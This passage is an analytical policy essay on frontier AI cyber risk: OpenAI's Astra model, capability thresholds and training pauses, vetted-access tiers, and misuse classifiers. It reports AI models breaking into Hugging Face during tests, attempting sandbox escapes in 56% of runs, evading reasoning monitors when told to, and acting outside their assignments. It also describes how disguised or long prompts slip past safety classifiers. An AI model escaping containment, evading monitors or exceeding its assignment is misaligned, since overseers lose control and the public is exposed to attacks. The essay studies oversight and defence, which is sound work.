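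Several thresholds also apply mainly to well-protected targets, and Harrow is not one. The example in Meta's first definition is a fully patched network with multi-factor login, while Harrow had not updated its web shop for a year. A model could rob Harrow and three hundred similar firms without meeting that definition or OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's High level might cover these attacks, since the model would remove a bottleneck to scale, but the firms would hardly count as "reasonably hardened". The Forum lists as an open question how to treat help that adds up across many novices, as opposed to help with one very large attack. This gap matters because most of the AI assistance recorded in real attacks has been throughput uplift.

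### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Test results are often inconclusive. OpenAI's Governance Framework explains that an easy test can rule out a dangerous ability, since a model that keeps failing at simple exploits almost certainly cannot break a hardened operating system. A model that passes the easy test still needs a harder one. In the meantime, when OpenAI could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it treated the model as having crossed it, even without direct evidence.

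This "cannot rule out" standard requires much less evidence than a finding that the model has the ability. It also becomes easier to meet as models improve, because they pass the easy tests that used to provide reassurance. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or instructions may improve its performance. Even on a fixed task, as calculated earlier, testers would need nearly 370 failures in a row to show that the success rate was below 1%.

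Acting on such weak evidence will produce false alarms, and whether they are worth it depends on the control. If OpenAI isolates a model and later finds it harmless, it has lost time and engineering work. If it waits for proof, it has to gather that proof by running a possibly dangerous model on demanding attack tasks, which is what its testers were doing when its models broke into Hugging Face. The model therefore needs to be contained before those tests begin. Even if OpenAI had thought there was only a 20% chance that Astra was at the Critical level, waiting would have meant taking that chance in a laboratory that had just failed to contain a weaker model.

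OpenAI had taken a similar approach before. It took extra precautions in June 2025 as its models approached the High level in biology, and in February 2026 it released the first model that it "treated as" High in cybersecurity.

### What OpenAI did about Astra in August

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of August 6, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

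OpenAI began moving Astra's tests into isolated environments, restricting the networks and tools the model could reach, and strengthening the protection of its parameters against theft. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, where the model takes actions as well as answering questions, including during training and evaluation. These controls reduce the danger inside the company without requiring it to know exactly what Astra can do. No authority had ordered them. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

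A larger pause became public on August 18, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results of tasks it attempts. OpenAI was also still holding back its largest planned run, and many Astra workloads had not yet moved to more secure systems. Smaller-scale training continued.

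It is unclear whether the Critical rule triggered this pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, and that its framework had committed it to pausing at that point. In its own post, OpenAI described only "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold, and named the Hugging Face incident as the other development behind its tighter standards. On September 1, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks after that incident to harden its training systems. However, Fortune also quotes the company saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

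Both the incident and the suspected capability probably contributed, and their effects cannot be separated using OpenAI's statements. But two controls follow specifically from the August 7 finding. OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements to Astra work because the model might be Critical. It also monitored every run in which Astra used tools, although its general rule for its strongest models required monitoring only during reinforcement learning and evaluations.

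OpenAI never reported halting all development of Astra. Whether it should have done so depends on when the Critical rule began to apply. On August 7 the company had not found that the model had crossed the threshold, and by the time it announced that finding, it considered the necessary safeguards to be in place. A strict reader could object that OpenAI treated an unresolved case as a crossing, so it should also have halted development in August. OpenAI could reply that it achieved the purpose of the halt by pausing all work that failed the new standard.

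### Why proof of danger came with a release

On September 1 OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, citing the model's benchmark results and the expert-led browser and operating-system tests described earlier. The examples it published fit the definition only loosely, because the definition requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems and the examples concern browser software and one operating system. OpenAI may have had further evidence, or it may have judged that a model able to break these products could break others.

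The same announcement said that Astra was nearly ready for release, and OpenAI began releasing it two days later. So OpenAI restricted Astra's development when the evidence of danger was weak and released the model once the evidence was strong. OpenAI's rules allow this because they separate a model's capability from its residual risk, the risk that remains after the controls are in place. A finding about capability determines how strong the safeguards must be, and the release decision depends on whether they are strong enough.

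By September, OpenAI had more evidence about both the danger and the safeguards. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, which gave models very hard tasks and the chance to try breaking into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its production safeguards, GPT‑5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

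Those are large improvements, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself. In addition, 8.5% of the forbidden requests got past the model's own refusals, leaving the classifiers and monitoring to catch them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that Astra's behaviour was harder to monitor than GPT‑5.6 Sol's. The monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and Astra sometimes evaded them when testers told it to. OpenAI pointed out that this happened mostly under instruction, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate restrictions overall. But monitoring is meant to catch the cases in which a model does misbehave, so this finding weakens the argument for release more than a similar problem elsewhere would.

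Along with the September finding, OpenAI introduced a limit on access. It released Astra broadly but initially gave only a small group of testers its advanced cyber abilities, with Daybreak Blue customers to follow. In early August there had been no customers to restrict. The controls changed partly because the evidence had become firmer, and partly because the danger now included malicious users as well as the model's own actions in the laboratory.

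OpenAI also sees a risk in holding models back. In January its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that deploying current models quickly was essential to making software more secure, because more powerful ones were coming. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* links this argument to the company's view that withholding a model is not a solution either. The argument is reasonable for people who maintain important software, but it is a weaker reason for a broad release, since most of Astra's users will never do that work.

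### The developer as its own judge

In this case OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged the results and decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* confirms that its leaders make the final decisions. They have a strong commercial interest in releasing models. Astra shows that they will sometimes accept delay, although a Critical rating also advertises how powerful a model is. In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general alleged that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth before safety.

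OpenAI has responded mainly by giving outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will receive "deep access". METR's work includes assessing alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo may publish its conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but cannot demand cuts just because a finding is unfavourable.

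Critics think the evaluators' access is too narrow. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

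Even the fuller access that Altman promised would answer only part of the objection. The initial assessments cover alignment and safeguards, so they may show whether OpenAI's protections work as it claims, but they don't independently check whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. Irregular's tests of Astra came closer to such a check, though Irregular had no power to decide how to act on the results.

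### Loose words and exact numbers

Several thresholds require uplift to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and each developer interprets these words for itself. The Forum found little agreement on what makes a target well protected. Two companies could therefore apply the same wording in good faith and reach opposite decisions, and an outsider could not easily prove that either had broken its promise.

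In its policy, as METR quotes it, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as offering flexibility while people are still learning how to assess these risks. METR names xAI and Magic as the developers that rely most heavily on benchmark scores. Numerical thresholds depend on the quality of the test, however. If a threshold had been a score on ExploitBench, contamination might have pushed a model past it without a matching gain in ability, and because Astra's score was perfect, the test could not have distinguished it from a stronger model.

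OpenAI combines the two approaches. Its Governance Framework uses preset scores as a sign that a model may have reached a threshold, then calls for expert testing and an overall judgement. This makes it easier to predict when a closer review will begin, but leaves the final decision just as open to discretion. A developer could reduce that problem by publishing the scores in advance and explaining afterwards which evidence changed its assessment.

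### Rules that their authors can rewrite

Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to control them. Axios reports that the company rolled back this commitment in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's stated reason was that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to add protections while others went ahead without strong ones.

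That argument is strongest against a long pause by a single company, which might leave the least careful developers in the lead. It is weaker against a pause of a few weeks. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and still released Astra on September 3. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it said was independent of any security incidents. So a developer may pause without having promised to, but customers, rivals and governments cannot base plans on a pause that the company is free to skip.

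OpenAI's rules also take competitors' behaviour into account. Its 2025 framework update covers the case where another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI began rewriting the framework as Astra approached the highest level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dated from 2023.

OpenAI had real reasons to revise this rule, although changing a rule just as it starts to matter invites suspicion. The rule based safeguards on a model's capability, which had left a dangerous test too lightly guarded. OpenAI had rated GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, as High rather than Critical. At the High level, the rule required safeguards against unauthorised actions only for large-scale internal use, and OpenAI's monitoring did not then cover every run in which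 a model could use tools.

Astra has also reached the highest of the three cyber tiers in OpenAI's Governance Framework, which has the same definition as the Critical level that Astra met. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to define at least one risk tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI will need a higher tier unless it has already added one.

The law does little to limit such rewriting. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but each company writes its own. OpenAI names its Governance Framework as the one that meets this requirement. Its promise to halt at Critical is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as its own approach and says sometimes goes beyond the law. That promise is therefore probably harder to enforce than the rules in the Governance Framework.

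OpenAI has moved away from relying on thresholds alone. After a model in training gained limited internet access on September 20, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The pause followed an incident rather than a new capability rating. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration. By November, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It was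 holding back GPT‑6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

Under a threshold rule, work continues until somebody finds enough evidence of danger, even if being unable to rule out danger counts as enough. A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must stop work until it has shown that it can proceed safely. This gives more protection when tests are poor, because missing evidence delays the work. But the developer still judges itself if it also assesses its own safety case.

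On December 1, OpenAI proposed common standards requiring each developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed a set capability limit. Shared standards would address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, since companies would no longer fall behind for being careful. InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have. OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published.

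## Who should be given access to the capability?

When OpenAI released Astra in September, it opened the model to the public but limited the advanced cyber abilities to a small group. The reason to select users instead of banning the capability is that a consultant testing Harrow's web shop and a thief robbing it may send a model the same request, but only the consultant has permission. According to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*, OpenAI argued in April that risk depends on who uses a system, how they use it and what access they have, as well as on what the model can do.

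### From application to withdrawal

Suppose Harrow hires Ines, a freelance consultant, to test its network, and she wants a model that will help her. She would go through several checks under OpenAI's trusted-access programme, now called Daybreak.

Someone who wants access starts by applying to OpenAI, which has separate routes for individuals, companies and governments. Anyone at a company can start the company's application, but an administrator has to submit it. OpenAI may ask what applicants do, which defensive tasks they plan and which account they will use. Signing a contract or buying a subscription does not guarantee approval.

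The next step is an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals show a government ID to Persona, an outside verification service, and go through "know your customer" checks. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Companies may go through an organisation-level review instead. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected that developers would have to prove their affiliation with an employer and that each could act for only one organisation.

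Ines must then promise to use the access properly. She may test only systems she owns or has explicit permission to test, and OpenAI's policy forbids exceeding that permission. OpenAI cannot check every future job in advance, so this step does little to stop a liar. But she can no longer use ignorance of the rules as an excuse, and OpenAI has clear grounds for closing her account if she breaks them.

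The account needs protection because a thief who can log in as Ines gets the access she was approved for. Individual members must have a physical security key, a small device that stores a login credential that can't be copied off it. OpenAI first set a deadline of September 1, then gave existing members until October 1. If Ines loses every way of signing in, she can use a saved recovery key, but she must then wait 48 hours. Support staff cannot reset her login, which is inconvenient for her but prevents an impostor from talking them into it.

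OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber, the most restricted model, only from IP addresses on an approved list. Daybreak's relaxed settings are off by default, even after approval. An administrator turns them on for particular staff or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must then turn them on too. As a result, most of a customer's everyday work still runs with the standard safeguards.

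Ines loses her approval if she turns off the extra account security or no longer has a valid key. To regain access, she has to fix the problem, verify her identity again and reapply. Support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. After correcting a technical problem in its own verification process, OpenAI also removed access from the affected individual accounts and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of success. Defenders who rely on the model during an emergency therefore need another way to work in case they lose access.

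### How the tiers developed

OpenAI launched the programme as Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as High in cybersecurity. Machine Herald's *OpenAI Introduces Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), an article written by an AI model, puts the accompanying grants at $10 million in credits. The first version relied on automated identity checks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI then added further tiers for people willing to prove they worked in cyber defence.

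By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* describes how each responded when a user asked for a working exploit for a known flaw. The public model refused, and the middle tier wrote the code. GPT-5.5-Cyber, then open only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, also ran the attack against a test server and took it over. OpenAI said this model was no more capable than the standard one, only less restrictive.

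In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue was for defensive work, such as examining malicious software and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red added models trained specifically for security research, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. Selected Red customers got access to GPT-6 Cyber on November 5. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks. At the end of November, GPT-6 Cyber still required separate approval.

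| Access at the end of November 2026 | Who can apply | Intended work | Models that refuse less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Writing secure code, reviewing and patching it | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Sorting and fixing flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on a customer's own defences, controlled research into flaws | Those above, plus Astra, the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, and GPT-5.6-Cyber |
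| Red with separate approval | Selected Red organisations | The most advanced authorised research | Those above, plus GPT-6 Cyber |

Blue now offers less on OpenAI's best models than it did in August, when it removed the outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's strongest models at the time. By late November, Blue customers without Red approval generally got the same safeguards as the public on Astra and all newer models. OpenAI says it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue, and Shao reports that the company has been expanding an early test of this. For now, Ines has to choose between the stronger model and one that refuses less, because individuals cannot apply for Red.

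### What a completion rate measures

A test OpenAI published in August provides the clearest evidence of how much the tiers differ. OpenAI staff wrote requests for advanced work, including developing exploit chains, bypassing logins and gaining privileges, then counted how often each model completed them.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
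| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on this test because it removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but not the model's own refusal training, so the model still refused nearly everything. OpenAI produced GPT-5.6-Cyber by training the model further to refuse less. The test's requests are much closer to Red's work than to the everyday work of examining alerts and fixing code, so the 2.0% doesn't mean that Blue is useless.

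These percentages measure how permissive a model is, not how safe it is, so a model that gave everyone whatever they asked for would score 100%. In one of OpenAI's published examples, the user asks for a program that gets around a Mac's protections and reads the browser's stored login data. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, and the other three models refused. The user doesn't say who owns the Mac. Ines might need such a program to show Harrow how exposed its laptops are, while a criminal might want it to empty somebody's accounts. A 95% completion rate could therefore be good or bad depending on who has access to the model, which the test doesn't measure.

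Completion rates do not measure skill either. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed only 2.0% of the sensitive requests, but OpenAI's post shows that it did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on the standard version of ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test mentioned earlier, and at finding flaws and writing them up. These results contradict Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, which reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed OpenAI's other models at every task. Sol evidently wrote exploits for the benchmark, so its refusals probably depend a good deal on how a user presents the task.

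A measure of safety would have to count harmful behaviour, such as how often a model acts outside its assignment. GPT-6 Cyber almost never did so in the OpenAI tests described earlier, but GPT-5.6-Cyber did in 5.51% of runs without safety instructions, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Yet on the day OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers, it opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. More people can therefore use the model that acts outside its assignment more often. That makes sense if OpenAI's main worry is a malicious user with a more capable model, but it is harder to justify if the worry is the model's own conduct. Safety instructions may narrow the gap between the two models in practice.

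### A short list or a long one

Anthropic and OpenAI initially made different choices about who should get access. In May, The Decoder reported that about 40 organisations had access to Mythos through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. By September, OpenAI's Daybreak had thousands of users in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026).

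Giving access to a short list of users can protect many people who are not on it. If Mozilla uses a restricted model to find and fix a flaw in Firefox, everyone at Harrow who installs the update benefits without Harrow needing an account. Maintainers of the most widely used software can also start repairs before attackers have an equally good model. O’Shei (2026) accepts this case for a head start in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*.

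Approving fewer organisations also reduces the number of ways access can leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its account. With 40 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. With 2,000, we should expect about 20 leaks a year. The real rate is unknown and surely varies between organisations, but a programme of Daybreak's size should plan for some leaks. But Daybreak keeps the model on OpenAI's servers or those of a cloud host, so a thief who steals an account can use the model until someone shuts the account but doesn't get a copy of it.

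The strongest objection to a short list is that it lets a private company decide who may defend themselves with the best tools. The company will tend to pick organisations it already knows, which are mostly large. O'Shei points out that big companies depend on open-source projects whose maintainers have no corporate security budget. Those maintainers have to deal with the flaws the new tools find, even if they can't use the tools themselves.

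A longer list reduces this problem, but OpenAI still decides who gets access. It considers, among other factors, the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem. That favours Cisco, whose products protect thousands of networks, over Harrow, which protects only itself. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. If OpenAI gave rejected applicants reasons and an independent appeal, it would have less arbitrary power, though dishonest applicants could use detailed reasons to learn what to change.

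How many people should get access depends on the capability. A model that helps Harrow understand a suspicious file gives an attacker little, so the case for wide access is strong. The case for narrower access is stronger when a model can turn hundreds of flaws into working exploits, because an attacker could do much more damage with a single leaked account, and a few software makers can deliver much of the defensive benefit to everyone else. OpenAI's tiers roughly follow this reasoning. It is weakest for cases in the middle, such as a small security firm that needs realistic exploits to test a client's defences but has little influence on the wider ecosystem.

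No single developer decides who gets access across the industry. Shao reports that Google now offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails. With several programmes, a defender whom one company wrongly rejects can apply to another. An attacker with false papers can also try each programme in turn, and needs only the least careful one to accept her.

### Defenders outside the programme

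The people responding to the break-in at Hugging Face last July could not use frontier models. Investigators have to show the model the attacker's code and ask how it works, and a filter may not distinguish this from any other request about malicious code. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, sees Daybreak Blue as the solution to this problem.

Blue solves this only for those who applied in time. If Harrow discovers the thief on a Saturday night, it cannot wait for an application to go through. OpenAI says the identity check may be quick, but the wider review and account setup take time. Incident responders therefore need approval before they have an incident. A faster emergency route would help, though attackers would try to use it, for instance by posing as victims.

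Even approved defenders have complained. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many had faced high refusal rates across frontier models. The Vanguard USA relayed a complaint that Blue's limits favour attackers with open-weight models, which has become more plausible since Blue stopped loosening the safeguards on the newest models.

Small organisations may lack the money and staff to use the capability even when they are given access. On September 3, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion for subsidised access, training and technical support. According to Help Net Security, the intended recipients include water systems, the electric grid, state and local government, community banks, nonprofits and open-source projects. Earlier, after attacks on American water systems, OpenAI gave affected states and utilities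 access, technical help and up to $1 million in free credits. Their teams reviewed code, wrote patches and confirmed the fixes while water service continued.

Help Net Security describes the headline billion as credit for OpenAI's own products, which OpenAI wants customers to use up within six months. The credit probably costs OpenAI less than its face value, and a utility that builds its security work around Daybreak may face a bill when the credit runs out. For a small water utility, the training may be worth more than the credit, because its main shortage is often people who can tell a serious finding from a trivial one. OpenAI is trying this out with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of public bodies, but has not said how many are in the first group.

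Harrow, a private seller of dental equipment, probably wouldn't qualify. But if its web shop runs on open-source software, the software's maintainers could apply, and Harrow would receive their fixes. It could also hire a security company that already has access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that approved partners can use the models on a client's behalf, but the client never gets direct access. This helps many small firms without each one needing approval. It also makes the partners more attractive targets, since a single partner may have permission to test hundreds of networks.

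### What vetting misses

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, says that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The wrong person can get access in several ways, and a check that stops one may not stop another.

**Stolen accounts.** The physical key protects against someone who tricks Ines into typing her password on a fake page, because the password is useless without the device. Programs that use a model usually identify themselves with an API key, a string of characters that anyone can copy. The approved network list stops a thief who copies the string from using GPT-6 Cyber on her own computer. If she has already broken into the customer's network, however, her requests will come from an approved address, so the list won't block them.

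**Insiders.** An employee who turns against the company has a genuine identity, a real job and her own security key, so she will pass every check described so far. The company can limit the damage by turning Daybreak on only for those who need it and keeping it within named projects. Having given her name may also deter her. Someone also has to notice what she is doing, which may be hard because Harrow's consultant might do the same things for good reasons.

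Checking an applicant's government ID makes it harder to use an invented name, but it does not prove that the applicant works in security, and a gang can recruit somebody whose papers are genuine. Organisation checks are meant to help, since a plausible company takes more work to fake than a job title. But a small, new security firm looks much like a front company, so a reviewer who rejects every doubtful application will shut out honest firms of the kind that already struggle to get access.

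A person's affiliation can change after they are vetted. If an employee leaves an approved company, an administrator can remove her access, but has to remember to do it. Approvals given to individuals are harder to keep current. OpenAI can detect that a member has unregistered her security key, but it may not learn that she has taken a job with a less scrupulous client. Asking members to confirm their work at regular intervals would catch some of these changes, but it would mean more paperwork for members whose work hasn't changed.

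Ines can also lose permission while her identity stays the same. Suppose her contract with Harrow ends on a Friday and she runs the same test on Monday. Her identity, key and network are still in order, but the test is now unauthorised. According to IBTimes Australia, OpenAI has given GPT-6 Cyber checks on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation. To catch Monday's test, such a check would need the contract's end date, which Harrow has but OpenAI probably doesn't.

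## Which requests can be blocked as they arrive?

When a request arrives, the developer doesn't know many facts about it, such as when Ines's contract ends. The developer has the text, any attached files and whatever it knows about the account. Automated checks have to use this information to decide within seconds whether the model may answer.

Suppose Ines has not yet applied for Daybreak and uses a public model. She uploads the open-source code of Harrow's web shop and asks for a working exploit for one flaw, so she can convince Harrow's owner to pay for a repair. The thief downloads the same code and sends the same request.

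### The model's trained refusal

Developers build the first layer into the model before any request arrives. They collect examples of good responses, such as explaining a flaw and its fix but declining to write the attack, and train the model to imitate them. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the better of several possible answers. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, security experts compare two replies to an ambiguous question, but another AI system can also compare them if it has written principles to follow. OpenAI also trains its models in simulated working environments, because an agent can do harm through the commands it runs as well as the text it writes.

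Refusal adds almost no delay or computation, since the model writes a different answer. It also allows partial help, so the model could explain to Ines how the flaw works and how to fix it without giving her the exploit.

Training changes the model's behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place, so a jailbreak or further training can bring the ability out again. Developers therefore add checks that don't depend on the model's own judgement.

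### Checks on the input, the model's activity and the output

An input classifier reads the request before the model answers. The simplest kind is a second language model with written instructions on what to flag. A developer can also train a classifier on thousands of labelled examples, which takes longer to set up but makes each check faster and use less computing. Even so, Anthropic's first trained classifiers increased the computing needed to run its model by 23.7%, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic's current checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web pages, so the code Ines attached could trigger a flag even if her message did not.

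A check that needs less computation uses the model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise patterns in them. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system flags the request. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's probes detected cyber misuse about as well as a language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

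Probes can fail badly on text unlike their training examples. One simple design missed 99% of attacks that placed a short harmful request in a very long prompt, because it averaged its scores over the whole prompt and the request hardly changed the result. A design that looked for the most suspicious short stretch missed 3%. Developers also usually have to retrain a probe for each new model version.

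Because probes use little compute but make mistakes, developers often use them to decide which requests need a closer look. Kramár and colleagues sent the roughly 8% of cases where the probe's result was unclear to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for higher-risk uses of Astra, the system pauses the answer when activations suggest that harmful content is coming. A separate check then blocks the answer or lets it continue.

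An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. This can catch a harmful reply to a request that looked innocent, but the user may already have read part of the reply. A user can also ask for the answer in disguised language, so that it seems harmless by itself. Anthropic addressed this with a classifier that checks each answer together with the request. It was harder to fool than the earlier pair of separate checks but cost about 50% more to run.

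Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computing needed by screening exchanges with a probe first. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. The system marked 0.05% of all requests for refusal, or about one in 110 of those the probe passed on. It used 3.5% as much computing as the earlier pair. But Anthropic built and tested it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where far fewer people than in cybersecurity have a legitimate reason to ask for something close to the forbidden help.

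OpenAI uses a similar sequence for all of Astra's conversations. A fast classifier checks whether the subject is cybersecurity or biology. If it is, a slower model compares the content with a list of threats and blocks anything high-risk. For users without trusted access, high-risk content includes searching for flaws on a large scale and building exploit chains.

### Why the wording is not enough

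The DeepMind tests show how much harder these judgements are in cybersecurity than in ordinary programming. The researchers tried each classifier on harmless coding requests, harmless security requests (such as a question about how a famous breach worked), and real attack requests. They also had a model hide attack requests inside stories.

| Classifier | Harmless coding requests flagged | Harmless security requests flagged | Plain attack requests missed | Disguised attack requests missed |
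|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 33.9% |
| The researchers' chosen probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 42.5% |

All three flagged harmless security requests at least nine times as often as harmless coding requests. This was partly deliberate. When Kramár and colleagues set the probe's threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a security request, and ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That is reasonable for a product with many ordinary users, but it means most of the errors affect people like Ines.

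Security researchers noticed the same problem with Anthropic's Fable 5. Matt Suiche of the security start-up Tolmo complained that asking for "secure code" was enough to trigger the filter, and he suspected that it reacted to keywords (The Context, 2026). Anthropic describes its classifiers as AI systems, but a trained classifier can also rely too heavily on vocabulary. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic tells users to expect frequent interruptions even on routine security work.

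Better language understanding would fix Suiche's example but not Ines's, because she and the thief sent identical requests. The Forum advises developers to consider who is asking, what kind of target is involved and whether the help would remove an important bottleneck for an attacker. Authorisation matters just as much. Ines could write that she has Harrow's permission, but so could the thief, so the evidence has to come from outside the message. Harrow could, for instance, prove control of the shop by placing a code from the developer on its website. This would stop the thief until she controlled the shop's machine, when she could place the code there herself.

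An account's permissions can greatly affect how many requests a model completes. OpenAI tested Astra on requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. The model completed 2.4% of them with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue permissions.

### A million requests

If malicious requests are rare, even an accurate classifier will block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose a developer receives one million cyber requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the rest. That is 950 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so only about 9% of the blocked requests are malicious.

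The developer could block fewer requests by narrowing the rule or by exempting verified users from the original one. Suppose the narrower rule catches 80% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. Suppose also that verified users send 80% of the legitimate requests and, because vetting is imperfect, 20 of the malicious ones. The table shows the effect of each change alone and of both together.

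| Rule | Malicious requests stopped | Malicious requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule for everyone | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Narrower rule for everyone | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| Original rule, verified users exempt | 931 | 69 | 1,998 | 32% |
| Narrower rule, verified users exempt | 784 | 216 | 200 | 80% |

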